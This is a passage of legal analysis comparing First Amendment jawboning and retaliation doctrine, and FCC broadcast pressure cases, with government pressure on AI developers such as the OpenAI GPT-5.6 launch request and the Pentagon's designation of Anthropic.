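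The current test for coercion comes from the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The plaintiff must point to conduct that someone could reasonably understand as a threat of official action, made to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. The Court agreed with the federal government's lawyer that the Constitution treats an official who promises to ignore violations in return for compliance like one who threatens to prosecute.

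AEI's *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation* sets out the separate test for retaliation. The plaintiff must have engaged in protected speech, and officials must have responded with an action serious enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again. They must also have had a retaliatory motive, without which they would not have acted.

### Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963)

Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable books and magazines. The commission sent a wholesale distributor lists of publications it found objectionable, although it had no power to ban a title or prosecute a seller. It reminded him of its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity and told him that the police had the lists too. A local officer then visited him to ask what he had done about the listed publications. The distributor withdrew them, although he could lawfully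 have sold many of them to adults.

The publishers sued, and the Court ruled for them with one dissent. The commission argued it only gave booksellers advice about their legal rights. Justice Brennan looked at how the scheme worked in practice. The notices read almost like orders, and the distributor had good reason to think ignoring them would lead to prosecution. The distributor could legally have thrown them away, but the Court held that his compliance was not voluntary.

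Brennan accepted that officials may privately consult a distributor before going to court if they are genuinely trying to help him obey a valid law. CAISI's ordinary testing resembles this kind of help, since the evaluators show developers the faults in their models. But Brennan had in mind a seller trying to obey an existing obscenity law, and there is no law on releasing AI models for a developer to obey.

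### Murthy v. Missouri (2024)

Two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials, alleging that people at the White House, the FBI, CISA and the public health agencies had pressed Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to remove or demote posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election, including the plaintiffs' own. A judge in Louisiana restricted the officials' contacts with the platforms, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version of his order.

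The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. Justice Barrett held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a personal injury that the defendants had caused and a court could remedy. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had often acted before the officials contacted them. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order governing future conduct, they also had to show that an official was likely to cause a platform to restrict one of them again. The officials' contacts with the platforms had become much less frequent by the time the plaintiffs sued.

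The users also claimed a right to read what other people would have posted. Barrett thought this would let almost any social media user sue over the censorship of someone else. To sue, a listener needs a specific connection to the speaker.

Justice Alito, in dissent, thought that one plaintiff, a health activist from Louisiana, had shown enough to sue. He also thought the pressure on Facebook was subtler than the pressure in *Vullo* but just as coercive. *Murthy* makes such pressure hard to challenge when the company that gave in is not the one suing, but it does not give officials permission to press platforms, because the majority did not disagree with Alito about the coercion.

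### NRA v. Vullo (2024)

Four weeks earlier, the Court had ruled unanimously for the National Rifle Association (NRA). Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, was investigating insurance that the NRA offered its members, and some of it broke state law. According to the NRA, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018, listed violations unrelated to the NRA, and said she would be less interested in them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. In April, she sent banks and insurers guidance letters encouraging them to review their links with the NRA and manage the risk to their reputations.

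An appeals court had found the letters even-handed in tone and the meeting a normal part of enforcing insurance law. Justice Sotomayor said the court was wrong to consider each event in isolation. The letters seemed less even-handed when read after a private meeting in which Vullo had offered leniency in exchange for cutting off gun groups. Vullo could criticize the NRA and penalize real violations, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish its advocacy.

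The Court was deciding only whether the NRA had a case to argue, so it assumed the NRA's allegations were true. The NRA still lost in July 2025, when the appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had made it clear that they were breaking the law.

Judges have since applied *Vullo* to the federal government. In May 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington struck down an executive order against the law firm Perkins Coie, which had angered Trump by representing his opponents. The order threatened the government contracts of the firm's clients, much as Vullo had pressured the NRA's insurers. Three other judges in Washington ruled for other firms that sued. Nine firms made deals with the administration instead, and no court ruled on whether the pressure on them was lawful.

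### Bambauer's case against jawboning

*Against Jawboning* (2015), by the law professor Derek Bambauer, explains why internet companies so often give in to such pressure. They carry huge amounts of other people's speech, earn little from any one item, and depend on officials' goodwill in many other matters. Seth Kreimer had argued in *Censorship by Proxy* (2006) that officials who can't silence a speaker will look for the weakest link between the speaker and the audience.

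Bambauer uses the word jawboning for threats that officials make at or beyond the limits of their authority. He sorts them by how much compulsion officials use and how clearly the law authorizes what they want. Tim Wu had defended informal threats because they let agencies respond to an uncertain industry. Bambauer answers that officials who regulate this way escape the public procedures that make a rule legitimate. He also finds the practice hard to reconcile with the Constitution's structure, even when a court would not strike it down.

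An AI developer isn't a weak link when its own launch is at stake, because it has far more to lose than Facebook had over a stranger's post. It has much less reason to fight over which customers get a model two weeks early, or how the model answers a question about vaccines. If Bambauer and Kreimer are right, officials would find it easier to influence these decisions than to stop a release.

### The four factors, and the request to OpenAI

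Several appeals courts tell persuasion from coercion by considering the official's word choice and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court called such considerations "just helpful guideposts." According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Gorsuch repeated the point in a separate opinion because he thought lower courts might apply the list too mechanically.

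No single factor decides a case. In 2015 an Illinois sheriff wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop handling payments for Backpage, a site that ran adult advertisements. He had no regulatory power over card companies, but his letter hinted at legal liability, and an appeals court ordered him to stop. In 2023 another appeals court considered a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Amazon to stop promoting a book about Covid-19. The letter was strongly worded, but one senator has no power to punish a retailer, and the court ruled against the book's authors.

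A court would have to apply the same factors to the request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

The tone of the request is almost entirely unknown because nobody has published the request or a record of Altman's conversation with Lutnick. Press reports describe officials as asking and advising, which sounds like persuasion. A plaintiff would have a much stronger case if officials wrote "you are not cleared to proceed" than if they wrote "we would be grateful if you considered a phased launch."

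The officials' authority points toward coercion, but the evidence is mixed. The two White House offices that made the request don't regulate AI companies, but Lutnick, who also spoke to Altman, runs the department that had put Anthropic's models under export controls 12 days before. The legal basis for those controls was doubtful, but under *Bantam Books* a court would ask what OpenAI could reasonably have feared, and Anthropic's models were still restricted when Lutnick and Altman spoke.

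OpenAI's reaction is partly public. Altman called the limited launch bad news, so the company clearly had not wanted it, but that doesn't show it was frightened. OpenAI was comfortable enough to criticise the process in its own launch announcement. The distributor in *Bantam Books* behaved more like someone who was frightened. Emails or board minutes might show that OpenAI was frightened too. Lloyd's board minutes helped the NRA in this way by recording that Vullo's investigation had turned the gun issue into a regulatory matter.

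There is no public evidence that anyone mentioned consequences. The Center for American Progress sees an implicit threat in the controls on Anthropic, and *Vullo* partly supports this because a threat need not be explicit. But in that case, Vullo had allegedly told Lloyd's what it would gain by complying. Here, a court would have to infer the threat to OpenAI from what the government did to another company for a different stated reason.

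On these facts, a complaint might survive a motion to dismiss, because judges at that stage draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. The plaintiff could then demand the missing records, which matter because the plaintiff would probably not win at trial on the public evidence alone. Even with proof of a threat, the plaintiff would still have to show that officials meant to suppress speech, when their stated concern was hacking.

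### Is releasing a model speech?

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects the release of an AI model, and the answer may differ for the model's weights, its outputs and its developer's choices.

The argument about weights goes back to the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle along with a paper explaining it. A district court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on it. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed about source code but did not decide whether object code, the version that computers run, was also speech. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the licensing rules before they decided it.

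People can read source code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights, which is a good reason to treat weights more like a machine part. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A developer of open models could reply that researchers learn from studying published weights. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI's customers never receive its weights.

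Outputs look much more like speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should cover what models write, mainly because users have rights to read it and to use it in their own speech. Mark and Scher similarly think the law likely protects text that people use a model to create, without giving the model any rights of its own. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that a developer doesn't know what its model will write and so is not communicating it to anyone.

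The leading recent ruling on whether a chatbot's words are protected speech came in May 2025 from Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida. The mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot had sued the company, which argued that the chatbot's words were protected. Conway said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that they were, and she let the mother pursue claims that the app was a defective product. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

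Even if outputs are speech, delaying a model doesn't forbid any particular statement. It is more like holding back a new printing press than banning a book. The Supreme Court gives the tools of speech some protection. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax aimed at newspapers' paper and ink. But in 1986 it let New York close a bookshop used for prostitution, because the state was responding to conduct that had nothing to do with the books. A delay over a model's hacking ability seems closer to the bookshop case, as long as hacking is the real reason.

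Developers also train a model to refuse some requests, present political disputes in a certain way and adopt a certain character, and these choices may be the most expressive part of the product. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court said that social media companies express themselves when they decide which posts to show. A developer could claim the same for the values it trains into a model. Justice Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether a company would still be expressing itself if it left the choice of posts to an AI system. Her doubt applies less to a developer that has written down the behaviour it wants and trained the model to follow it.

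### Prior restraint, and why the reason for delay matters

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens rather than punishing the speaker afterward. American courts disfavor it more than almost any other limit on speech, because the public never gets to judge what it has missed. In *Bantam Books*, one of the main precedents for this position, the Court treated Rhode Island's informal lists as a system of prior restraint, even though no law required distributors to consult the commission.

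Critics soon called the June controls on Anthropic a prior restraint. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes a description of them as "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk". If the controls did restrain speech, a security reason might not be enough to justify them. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could not stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

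Mark and Scher distinguish such bans on information from product licensing. They think a rule classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to accept an approval process for model releases, even if models count as speech, because a proper process contains safeguards for developers.

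In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court listed the safeguards that a film censorship system must have. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must go to court to defend a refusal, and the court must rule promptly. The review in Executive Order 14409 has none of these safeguards for a public launch. The government can answer that it doesn't need them because nobody has to take part. That answer depends on the review being voluntary in practice, so a plaintiff who proved coercion would also have proved much of the case for an unlawful restraint.

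Courts would still judge a security delay less strictly than a demand about content. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, but applied a fairly lenient test because the government's main worry was the data China could collect on Americans, regardless of which videos they watched. Officials who delay a model because it can break into power stations have a similar argument, though a slightly weaker one, because Congress had passed the TikTok law after long debate.

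Suppose instead that officials told a developer its model would clear review faster if it criticised the president less. They would be demanding a change to speech because of its viewpoint, and no finding about the model's hacking skills would justify that. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly make such demands a condition of release. It points to Trump's executive order against "woke AI", which sets ideological conditions for models the government buys. There is no public evidence of a content demand in a pre-release review. But the government is withholding the framework, and a single conversation with a developer could cover both security and politics.

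### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test of how courts treat an administration that punishes an AI developer. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026.

The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the service.

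Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. Formal papers followed on 3 March under two procurement statutes.

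Lin blocked these measures in March and ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims in August. Hegseth's and Trump's words were strong evidence of motive, and a Pentagon official had complained in an internal memo that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, and Lin found that it had not. A day after the formal designation, the same official had emailed Amodei about contract terms to say "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

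The government argued that a company bargaining over a contract isn't engaging in speech. Lin replied by citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court had rejected a similar attempt to treat pressure on business relationships as unrelated to expression. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something it thinks wrong is not automatically punishment for speech, but that the officials' attacks on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" suggested they were punishing speech as well.

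Lin protected what Anthropic said about its models and did not need to decide whether the models themselves are speech. In pre-release review, a developer that declined to postpone a launch and then received an export letter from the government would therefore have a better retaliation claim if it had publicly explained its objections. If it had declined quietly, it may have only its conduct to point to.

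Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon. He agreed that national security can't end judicial review, but thought Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of vital technology keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't explain why contractors had to stop buying Claude for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic also could not enforce its restrictions by technical means, since it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it.

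The federal appeals court in Washington, which has exclusive jurisdiction over designations under the second statute, reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges thought Anthropic had not shown that the designation had chilled its speech, and they regarded its likely losses as mainly financial. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

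CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority gave the Pentagon more deference because the case involved national security. It held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without a bad motive, because the statute covers "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson objected that, on this reading, any contractor willing to enforce ordinary limits on its product would become a threat.

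The two rulings partly concern different laws. The statute before Lin covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before the Washington court covers manipulation by "any person", so one designation could be lawful and the other not. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because Lin found unlawful retaliation, whereas the Washington court concluded, as quoted by Krumins and Ligon, that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits" set by the statute or the Constitution.

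Neither result is final. Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal the California ruling. Until higher courts settle the matter, a developer can't count on judges to examine whether a national security claim is genuine, even when officials have announced their anger on social media.

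Some people think the June export letter was further retaliation against Anthropic. Brown wrote in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* that it looked like payback, and noted that the day after the letter, Hegseth celebrated his earlier break with the company. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, denied any connection and said the aim was to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon". Anthropic has not brought a retaliation claim over the letter. Such a claim would be weaker than in the Pentagon case because Amazon's report came between the break and the letter, and the government would say it would have acted on that report against any company. To answer this, Anthropic would need to show that officials knew of similar weaknesses in a rival's model and did nothing.

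### Who would sue?

OpenAI was best placed to challenge the request about GPT-5.6, but it chose to cooperate. It will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon, but only after the government had cut off its federal business and told contractors to avoid it, which was much more harmful than a 12-day delay.

In *Bantam Books*, the distributor cooperated and the publishers sued. Here, OpenAI's customers would be in the publishers' position. The users in *Murthy* couldn't show that officials had caused the platforms' decisions, but OpenAI's customers could cite its public statement that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. To dispute causation, the government would point to the company's own stated reasons for caution. A business with a contract for the new model would have a closer connection to OpenAI than a member of the public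 who hoped to try it.

Such a customer would still struggle to win a remedy in court. GPT-5.6 is now on general sale, so an order to release it would be pointless. To get an order about future models, the customer would need evidence that officials are likely to delay another model it wants. Damages are probably unavailable, because the Supreme Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to let people sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. The NRA could seek damages from Vullo because she worked for a state, but immunity defeated its claim.

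Trade associations might be more willing to sue, since they can act for members that don't want to confront the government alone. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in the Washington court for several associations, argues that the measures against Anthropic threatened their members' First Amendment rights. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute also backed Anthropic in California. But all of them were supporting a company that had already sued. To bring a case themselves, the associations would need a member that had been injured, and the obvious candidates are the developers that prefer to cooperate.

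Officials sometimes make a lawsuit easier by publicizing their demands. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Attorney General Pam Bondi said publicly that her department had demanded the removal. When the app's developer sued two months later, he already knew who had pressed Apple and what they wanted. Officials who privately ask for changes to an AI model are unlikely to disclose their requests, and a user would have no way of knowing that an answer was missing because an official had objected to it.

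Bambauer doubted that lawsuits alone would control jawboning, and also proposed legal limits, more openness and reputational damage for officials who practise it. Brown reported in June that Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz had introduced the JAWBONE Act to curb indirect government censorship on social media, television and AI systems. Because the bill is aimed at censorship, it would not obviously help a developer if officials delayed its model for being too good at hacking.

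## Broadcast regulation: pressure backed by a licence

For decades the FCC, which licenses American radio and television stations, influenced programmes that Congress had forbidden it to censor. Stations had to renew their licences with the commission, so a disapproving speech or letter from it could change what they aired without any rule or order. Lawyers call this "regulation by raised eyebrow". It is probably the closest American precedent for the AI review. One episode went to a full trial, with the companies' private memos in evidence.

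### How a licence becomes leverage

Section 326 of the Communications Act of 1934 denies the FCC any power of censorship, but the Act also allows the commission to renew a licence only if renewal serves the public interest. These provisions are hard to reconcile, because the commission can hardly judge the public interest without some view of what the station broadcasts. The maximum licence term was three years until 1981 and is now eight.

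The commission rarely refused to renew a licence because of a station's programmes, and it seldom needed to. A station cannot operate without a licence, and even a contested renewal can mean years of legal fees, so an owner may drop a programme to avoid a small risk of either. The national networks do not need licences as networks, but they own licensed stations in the biggest cities and depend on hundreds of licensed affiliates.

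### From the Blue Book to "topless radio"

In March 1946 the FCC published a report that the industry called the Blue Book, after its cover. The commission complained that stations promised local and public affairs programmes when they applied for licences and then filled the time with advertising. At renewal, it would now consider how much time the station gave to unsponsored programmes, local live programmes and discussion of public issues, and whether the station carried too many advertisements. The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, denounced this as censorship. The commission questioned some stations but never took away a licence for failing the Blue Book's standards, so no court ruled on the document itself. The closest test came in 1948, when the federal appeals court in Washington let the commission prefer one applicant for a new station partly because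 that applicant planned to keep more time free of sponsors.

On 5 March 1971 the FCC issued a notice about songs that promoted or glorified illegal drugs. The commission told stations that they had to know what the lyrics of their records meant, and suggested that those that didn't might not deserve their licences. FCC staff also passed on a list of 22 suspect songs, which the commission disowned some weeks later. Some stations stopped playing doubtful records. The commission then explained that nobody had to screen every song in advance, but the company that ran Yale University's student station sued anyway. It lost in *Yale Broadcasting v. FCC* (1973), because the appeals court thought the commission had only reminded stations of an existing duty to know what they were broadcasting.

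Yale at least had a document to challenge, because the commission had "formally issued an authoritative statement of policy", as Ferguson (1976) later noted in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*.

In 1973 the FCC targeted "topless radio", daytime phone-in shows on which listeners described their sex lives. In late March it opened an inquiry into indecent broadcasts, and its chairman, Dean Burch, attacked the format in a speech to the NAB's convention. Stations around the country soon dropped the format or toned it down. In April the commission proposed a $2,000 fine against the owner of a station in Oak Park, Illinois, which paid instead of fighting. A citizens' group and the Illinois branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) went to court on the listeners' behalf. In *Illinois Citizens Committee v. FCC* (1974) the appeals court upheld the fine, holding that the commission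 could treat the broadcasts as obscene. Chief Judge David Bazelon wanted the full court to rehear the case and examine how the speech and the inquiry had helped drive a whole format off the air, but the court declined.

In both lawsuits the judges reviewed the commission's formal act, a notice in one case and a fine in the other. They said much less about the pressure around it.

### The family viewing hour

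In June 1974 the House Appropriations Committee told the FCC to report by the end of the year on "specific positive actions" to protect children from televised violence and obscenity, and mentioned "punitive action" if it failed. Richard Wiley, who had succeeded Burch as chairman, had to respond but believed that formal rules about programme content would raise serious constitutional problems. He took a different approach, and Warren Ferguson, a federal judge in Los Angeles, later heard weeks of testimony about it.

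Wiley's assistant first asked the NAB to toughen its Television Code, a set of standards for broadcasters. The NAB's code board refused at the start of October. On 4 October, the FCC's staff gave Wiley several proposals, one of which recommended emphasising "jaw-boning". The staff reasoned that the commission couldn't censor a programme but had to decide whether renewing a licence served the public interest. They expected that if it announced in advance what it considered against the public interest, stations would understand what that meant for their renewals.

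Wiley preferred to do something "more quick and more dramatic" than a formal proceeding. But he let the staff keep drafting formal proposals, and the trade press reported this. Network executives read the trade press closely, and Ferguson found that the drafting made the threat of official action more believable.

On 10 October, Wiley told broadcasters in Illinois that if they did not regulate themselves, the government might have to act "whether you like it or whether I like it". On 7 November, he suggested to the networks' Washington vice-presidents that programmes needing a warning should not run before about 9 pm. Two weeks later he met the network presidents in his office for two hours.

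NBC and ABC told Wiley they already had suitable policies. Arthur Taylor of CBS agreed that there was a problem but wanted the whole industry to act, because when CBS improved its children's programmes, independent stations picked up the shows it dropped and took the audience. Wiley replied that the FCC could perhaps deal with the independents by adding questions about sex and violence to the licence renewal form. David Adams of NBC wrote in a memo that the chairman had made "some not very veiled threats". Wiley didn't press the idea when he saw how hostile the executives were.

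They did not forget it, though. On 27 November, Adams advised NBC's president that a common policy would be better than "driving the matter to regulatory action". NBC already showed family programmes in its opening slot, so the policy would have changed little on screen at first. NBC had resisted a public commitment so that it could change its schedule if audiences' tastes changed.

CBS first drafted a letter to Wiley. On 18 December the *New York Times* reported that he might use the prospect of public hearings as leverage. Taylor was furious, because anything CBS did now would look like surrender, and he told Wiley to keep quiet. CBS addressed that day's draft to the head of the NAB's code board instead. Wiley phoned NBC's president and said he had never meant to threaten anyone, but that the commission would open an inquiry if the networks didn't agree to something. In Ferguson's view,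 Wiley had made the same threats again, but "as a friend, not as a foe".

The public had no part in these talks. Nicholas Johnson, a former commissioner who then led a citizens' group, asked to observe them, and Wiley said his presence would serve no useful purpose. In April 1975 the NAB announced the family viewing policy as an amendment to its code. Broadcasters were to keep entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience out of the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it. The FCC had taken no formal action, and its report to Congress recommended none.

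The writers', directors' and actors' guilds sued, along with Tandem, the producer of the comedy *All in the Family*, but the networks did not. On 4 November 1976, Ferguson ruled largely in the plaintiffs' favour. He held that the FCC could make suggestions about programmes, but that Wiley's threats violated the First Amendment. The threats also violated the APA, because the commission had used pressure to impose a new policy, avoiding the public debate that comes with making a rule. Ferguson found that the networks had violated the First Amendment too, by enforcing the government's policy in place of their own judgement.

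Three years later a federal appeals court threw out the judgment. It held that the FCC should consider the dispute first, under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction, which lets judges wait for the views of an expert agency. The court did not decide that Wiley had behaved properly. It counted five meetings, three speeches and several phone calls, and noted that governments had long used jawboning under one name or another (Sneed, 1979, *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc.*). But Judge Sneed was less certain than Ferguson that the pressure had caused the policy, or that the right to choose programmes belonged so completely to the stations. He thought licensees were "to a degree trustees for the benefit of the public".

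In 1983 the Federal Communications Commission, which was both the expert agency and a defendant, concluded that its former chairman had done nothing unlawful. By then the National Association of Broadcasters had abandoned its code because of a separate antitrust case about advertising.

### Proof and remedies

The plaintiffs in *Writers Guild* had better evidence than almost anyone else who complains of informal pressure. Executives had written down what Wiley said and how they understood it. Causation was still open to dispute, because Congress, many viewers and apparently Taylor also wanted less violence on television.

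Ferguson answered the point about Taylor persuasively by noting that when CBS executives explained the plan to their chairman, William Paley, they talked about satisfying the public, Congress and the FCC, not about Taylor's moral convictions. The case against NBC's independence is even stronger, since Adams cited regulatory action in his memo as a reason for going along. On this record, Ferguson's finding that the pressure mattered looks more convincing than Sneed's doubts, although it is harder to say that the policy would not have existed without Wiley.

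The CBS drafts are a reason not to rely too heavily on a company's public explanation. When CBS changed the addressee of a letter, pressure from a regulator began to look like self-regulation. OpenAI was more open about GPT-5.6, citing both the government's request and its own caution, but only records like NBC's would show how much each mattered.

The plaintiffs won at trial, but the judgment would have given them little even if it had survived. Ferguson refused to abolish the family hour, because each station was entitled to adopt it freely. He also refused to make CBS move *All in the Family* back to its old slot. Sovereign immunity protected the government, but not the networks, from damages, and the plaintiffs could not recover their lawyers' fees. The FCC could not enforce the policy, but Ferguson would not declare every future suggestion about programmes unlawful. His remedy depended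 on broadcasters making their own programming decisions again, while they still had to renew their licences with the same commission.

### Carr, Kimmel and ABC's licences

In September 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr objected to a monologue by ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said companies could do this "the easy way or the hard way", and that there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead" if they took no action on Kimmel (quoted in ABC 2026, a later filing with the commission). Within hours, two big owners of ABC affiliates said they would stop showing the programme, and ABC suspended it. One of the owners, Nexstar, needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger. After a public outcry, Kimmel was back on ABC within a week. Neither ABC nor the affiliates sued.

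Wiley hinted for months at what the commission might do. Carr mentioned the consequence when he made the demand, which would make coercion easier to prove under the modern test, but the programme was off the air before any court could have considered the matter.

The commission acted formally the following spring. After Kimmel made a joke about the president, Melania Trump posted on 27 April 2026 that "enough is enough" and that ABC should act, according to a records request by the ACLU (2026). The president also called for Kimmel to be fired. The next day the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal within 30 days. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) reported that those renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028. The commission had not used its power to call in licences early for more than 50 years, and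 had never used it against all of a network's own stations at once, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026).

The FCC said the order had nothing to do with jokes. It was investigating whether the diversity programmes of Disney, ABC's owner, discriminated unlawfully, and said it could not get the documents it needed. That might justify some kind of enforcement action, but it doesn't explain why Carr suggested in July that ABC's decision not to air a speech by Trump would come up in the renewal proceeding, since a network's choice of speeches has no bearing on whom it hires. The Reporters Committee (2026), a press freedom group, cited that suggestion in its comments to the commission.

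On 29 May, a day after ABC's stations filed under protest, the FCC issued a notice reminding every broadcaster of its public interest obligations, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026). The head of the NAB complained that the ABC order was "creating uncertainty for all broadcasters".

ABC sued in August, and on 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan in Washington blocked the early review while the case continues. "This is not a close case," she wrote, finding that ABC would probably prove retaliation for its speech. She reasoned that the possible loss of a licence was enough to chill "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". The appeals court in *Writers Guild* had wanted the FCC to go first. AliKhan stepped in before the commission had finished, but she had a written order that it could not deny issuing.

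ABC also asked her to stop the FCC from using "any actions, formal or informal" to coerce it over its programmes. She refused because the network had not specified what future threats it feared beyond the early renewals (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). So the injunction covers the renewal proceeding but not another interview like the one in 2025. An AI developer might face the same problem, because a judge could suspend an export letter fairly easily but would struggle to write an order against future phone calls.

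Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, called it "a paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged". That fairly describes the ruling, but ABC was under review for seven months first, and the dispute isn't over. The FCC said the decision was wrong on the facts and the law, and four days later Rawden (2026) reported in *The FCC Still Has ABC And Jimmy Kimmel In Its Sights* that more legal action was coming.

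### How far the comparison with AI holds

Wiley's position in 1974 was much like that of officials dealing with AI developers now. Politicians wanted something done about a real public worry, and he doubted he could lawfully order it, but he had another power over the same companies that he could mention instead. The networks took the threat seriously even though he thought carrying it out might be unconstitutional. AI developers have similar reasons to take a legally doubtful export letter seriously.

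AI developers also meet officials more often than broadcasters did. A station's licence came up for renewal every three years, while Google announced two leading models within a month in the autumn of 2026. Each launch gives officials another chance to request something.

Informal pressure is easier still in frontier AI because there are fewer firms. Nearly 1,000 television stations were broadcasting at the time of the family viewing case, according to Cooper's *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*. Wiley could talk privately to three networks, but he needed speeches and a trade association's code to reach everyone else. Much of this was public, so the plaintiffs could trace the pressure. Only five developers have testing agreements with CAISI, so an official can contact all of them privately in an afternoon.

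With so few competitors, a developer may also share Taylor's worry that a company holding back alone will lose customers to the others, so it might prefer pressure on the whole industry to a request aimed only at itself. The accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026 resembles the NAB's code in that the companies promised to police themselves, but there is no public evidence that officials threatened anyone to get it.

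The analogy is weaker on content. FCC officials objected to words and images, from drug lyrics to Kimmel, because of what audiences might hear or see. The stated worry about Fable and GPT-5.6 was hacking, so a developer could not simply use ABC's argument unless officials also demanded that a model give different political answers.

Scarcity is another difference, and this one helps developers. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed closer regulation of broadcasters than of newspapers because more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies. In 1997, the Court declined to extend that reasoning to the internet. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argued in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that AI models are not scarce like the airwaves, because anyone can download an open one. Frontier models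 are scarcer than that suggests, since few companies can afford to build them. But the government doesn't own the means of building them or allocate the right to do so, and it would have trouble calling OpenAI a trustee of public property, as Sneed could call a television station.

The biggest difference is that AI developers hold no licence that can lapse. A station must apply for renewal, and the commission must find that renewal serves the public interest. Officials who dislike an AI launch must use some other power and may have to defend that use in court. The threat behind a request to an AI developer is therefore less certain than the one behind Wiley's, at least if the developer has never received an export letter.

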